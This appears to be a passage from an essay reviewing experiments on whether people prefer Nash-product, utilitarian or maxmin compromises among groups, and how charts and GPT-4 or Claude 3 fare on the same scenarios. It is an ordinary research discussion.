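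In one scenario, the first proposal saves three groups $51, $1 and $1 per medical visit, the second saves them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saves each group $51. The second has the highest total, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has the highest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the total, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. The main results come from 216 answers in each of the four conditions, all to scenarios where the utilitarian and Nash rules disagreed.

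| | With one or both charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Nash proposal | 67 to 76% | 54% |
| Chose the utilitarian proposal | 11 to 18% | 17% |
| Chose correctly when both rules agreed | 64 to 76% | 42% |

Participants clearly preferred the Nash proposal, even those who saw only the chart designed to show totals. The last row is a check on whether people understood the task. Participants who saw only numbers did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Many may have found it difficult to compare nine numbers in every scenario. Participants also preferred the Nash proposal in a separate test with outcomes anywhere from 1 to 101.

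However, the main scenarios can't distinguish support for the Nash rule from support for protecting the worst-off. Every outcome in them was 1, 51 or 101. A proposal that gives any group 1 has a product of at most 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201, while one that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. The Nash rule therefore always picks a proposal with the highest minimum, and with these three numbers it ranks all possible proposals in the same order as leximin. People who chose the third proposal in the example may have been intuitively multiplying, or may just have wanted to avoid leaving a group with one dollar.

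The paper also reports a strong preference for the Nash proposal over the maxmin one where the two differ. With outcomes of 1, 51 and 101, they can differ only when maxmin has a tie. Maxmin is controversial because it allows large losses to others for a small gain to the worst-off group, and testing those trades requires more varied outcomes.

Earlier experiments on distributive justice give maximin little support. *Intuitions of Compromise* reports that Bruner's participants preferred resource distributions with the highest total to those with the highest minimum, and that Frohlich and colleagues found a similar result. Rawls expected people in the original position to choose maximin, but these findings suggest that it doesn't match ordinary judgment. They don't refute his argument, because people can prefer an unfair distribution.

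The results for the utilitarian rule seem inconsistent, since it beat maxmin in the earlier experiments but lost to a choice consistent with maxmin in the later one. The size of the stakes may explain this. In the health scenarios, the utilitarian proposal often leaves a group with almost nothing when another proposal would give it a reasonable share. The wording may matter too, because people asked for the best "compromise" are likely to look for something every group could accept. They might have given more utilitarian answers if asked about the best use of public money.

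A developer also faces a harder problem than the participants did, because reward models provide neither a common unit across groups nor certainty about the outcomes. Each scenario stated the outcomes exactly and used the same unit (dollars, days or minutes) for every group.

The utilitarian and Nash rules may not disagree often in practice. *Intuitions of Compromise* applied both to three existing datasets. They gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 everyday moral dilemmas, 89 of 12,600 Moral Machine cases and 3 of 291 cases from a third dataset. When the researchers drew outcomes at random between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed about 17 percent of the time. These rates are only rough guides because they depend heavily on how one turns each case into numbers.

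The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The 2023 version of GPT-4 preferred the Nash proposal to the utilitarian one even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where the two rules agreed, it did better than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product, though it did so in every condition when the outcomes were more varied. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models did worse.

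Current models are far more capable, so these results may not apply to them. The control questions would still be worth repeating with any model that developers use to judge compromises. Without those questions, GPT-4 would have seemed to share people's intuitions, but in some of the simplest cases it failed to pick the proposal that ranked best under both rules and that most people shown charts preferred.
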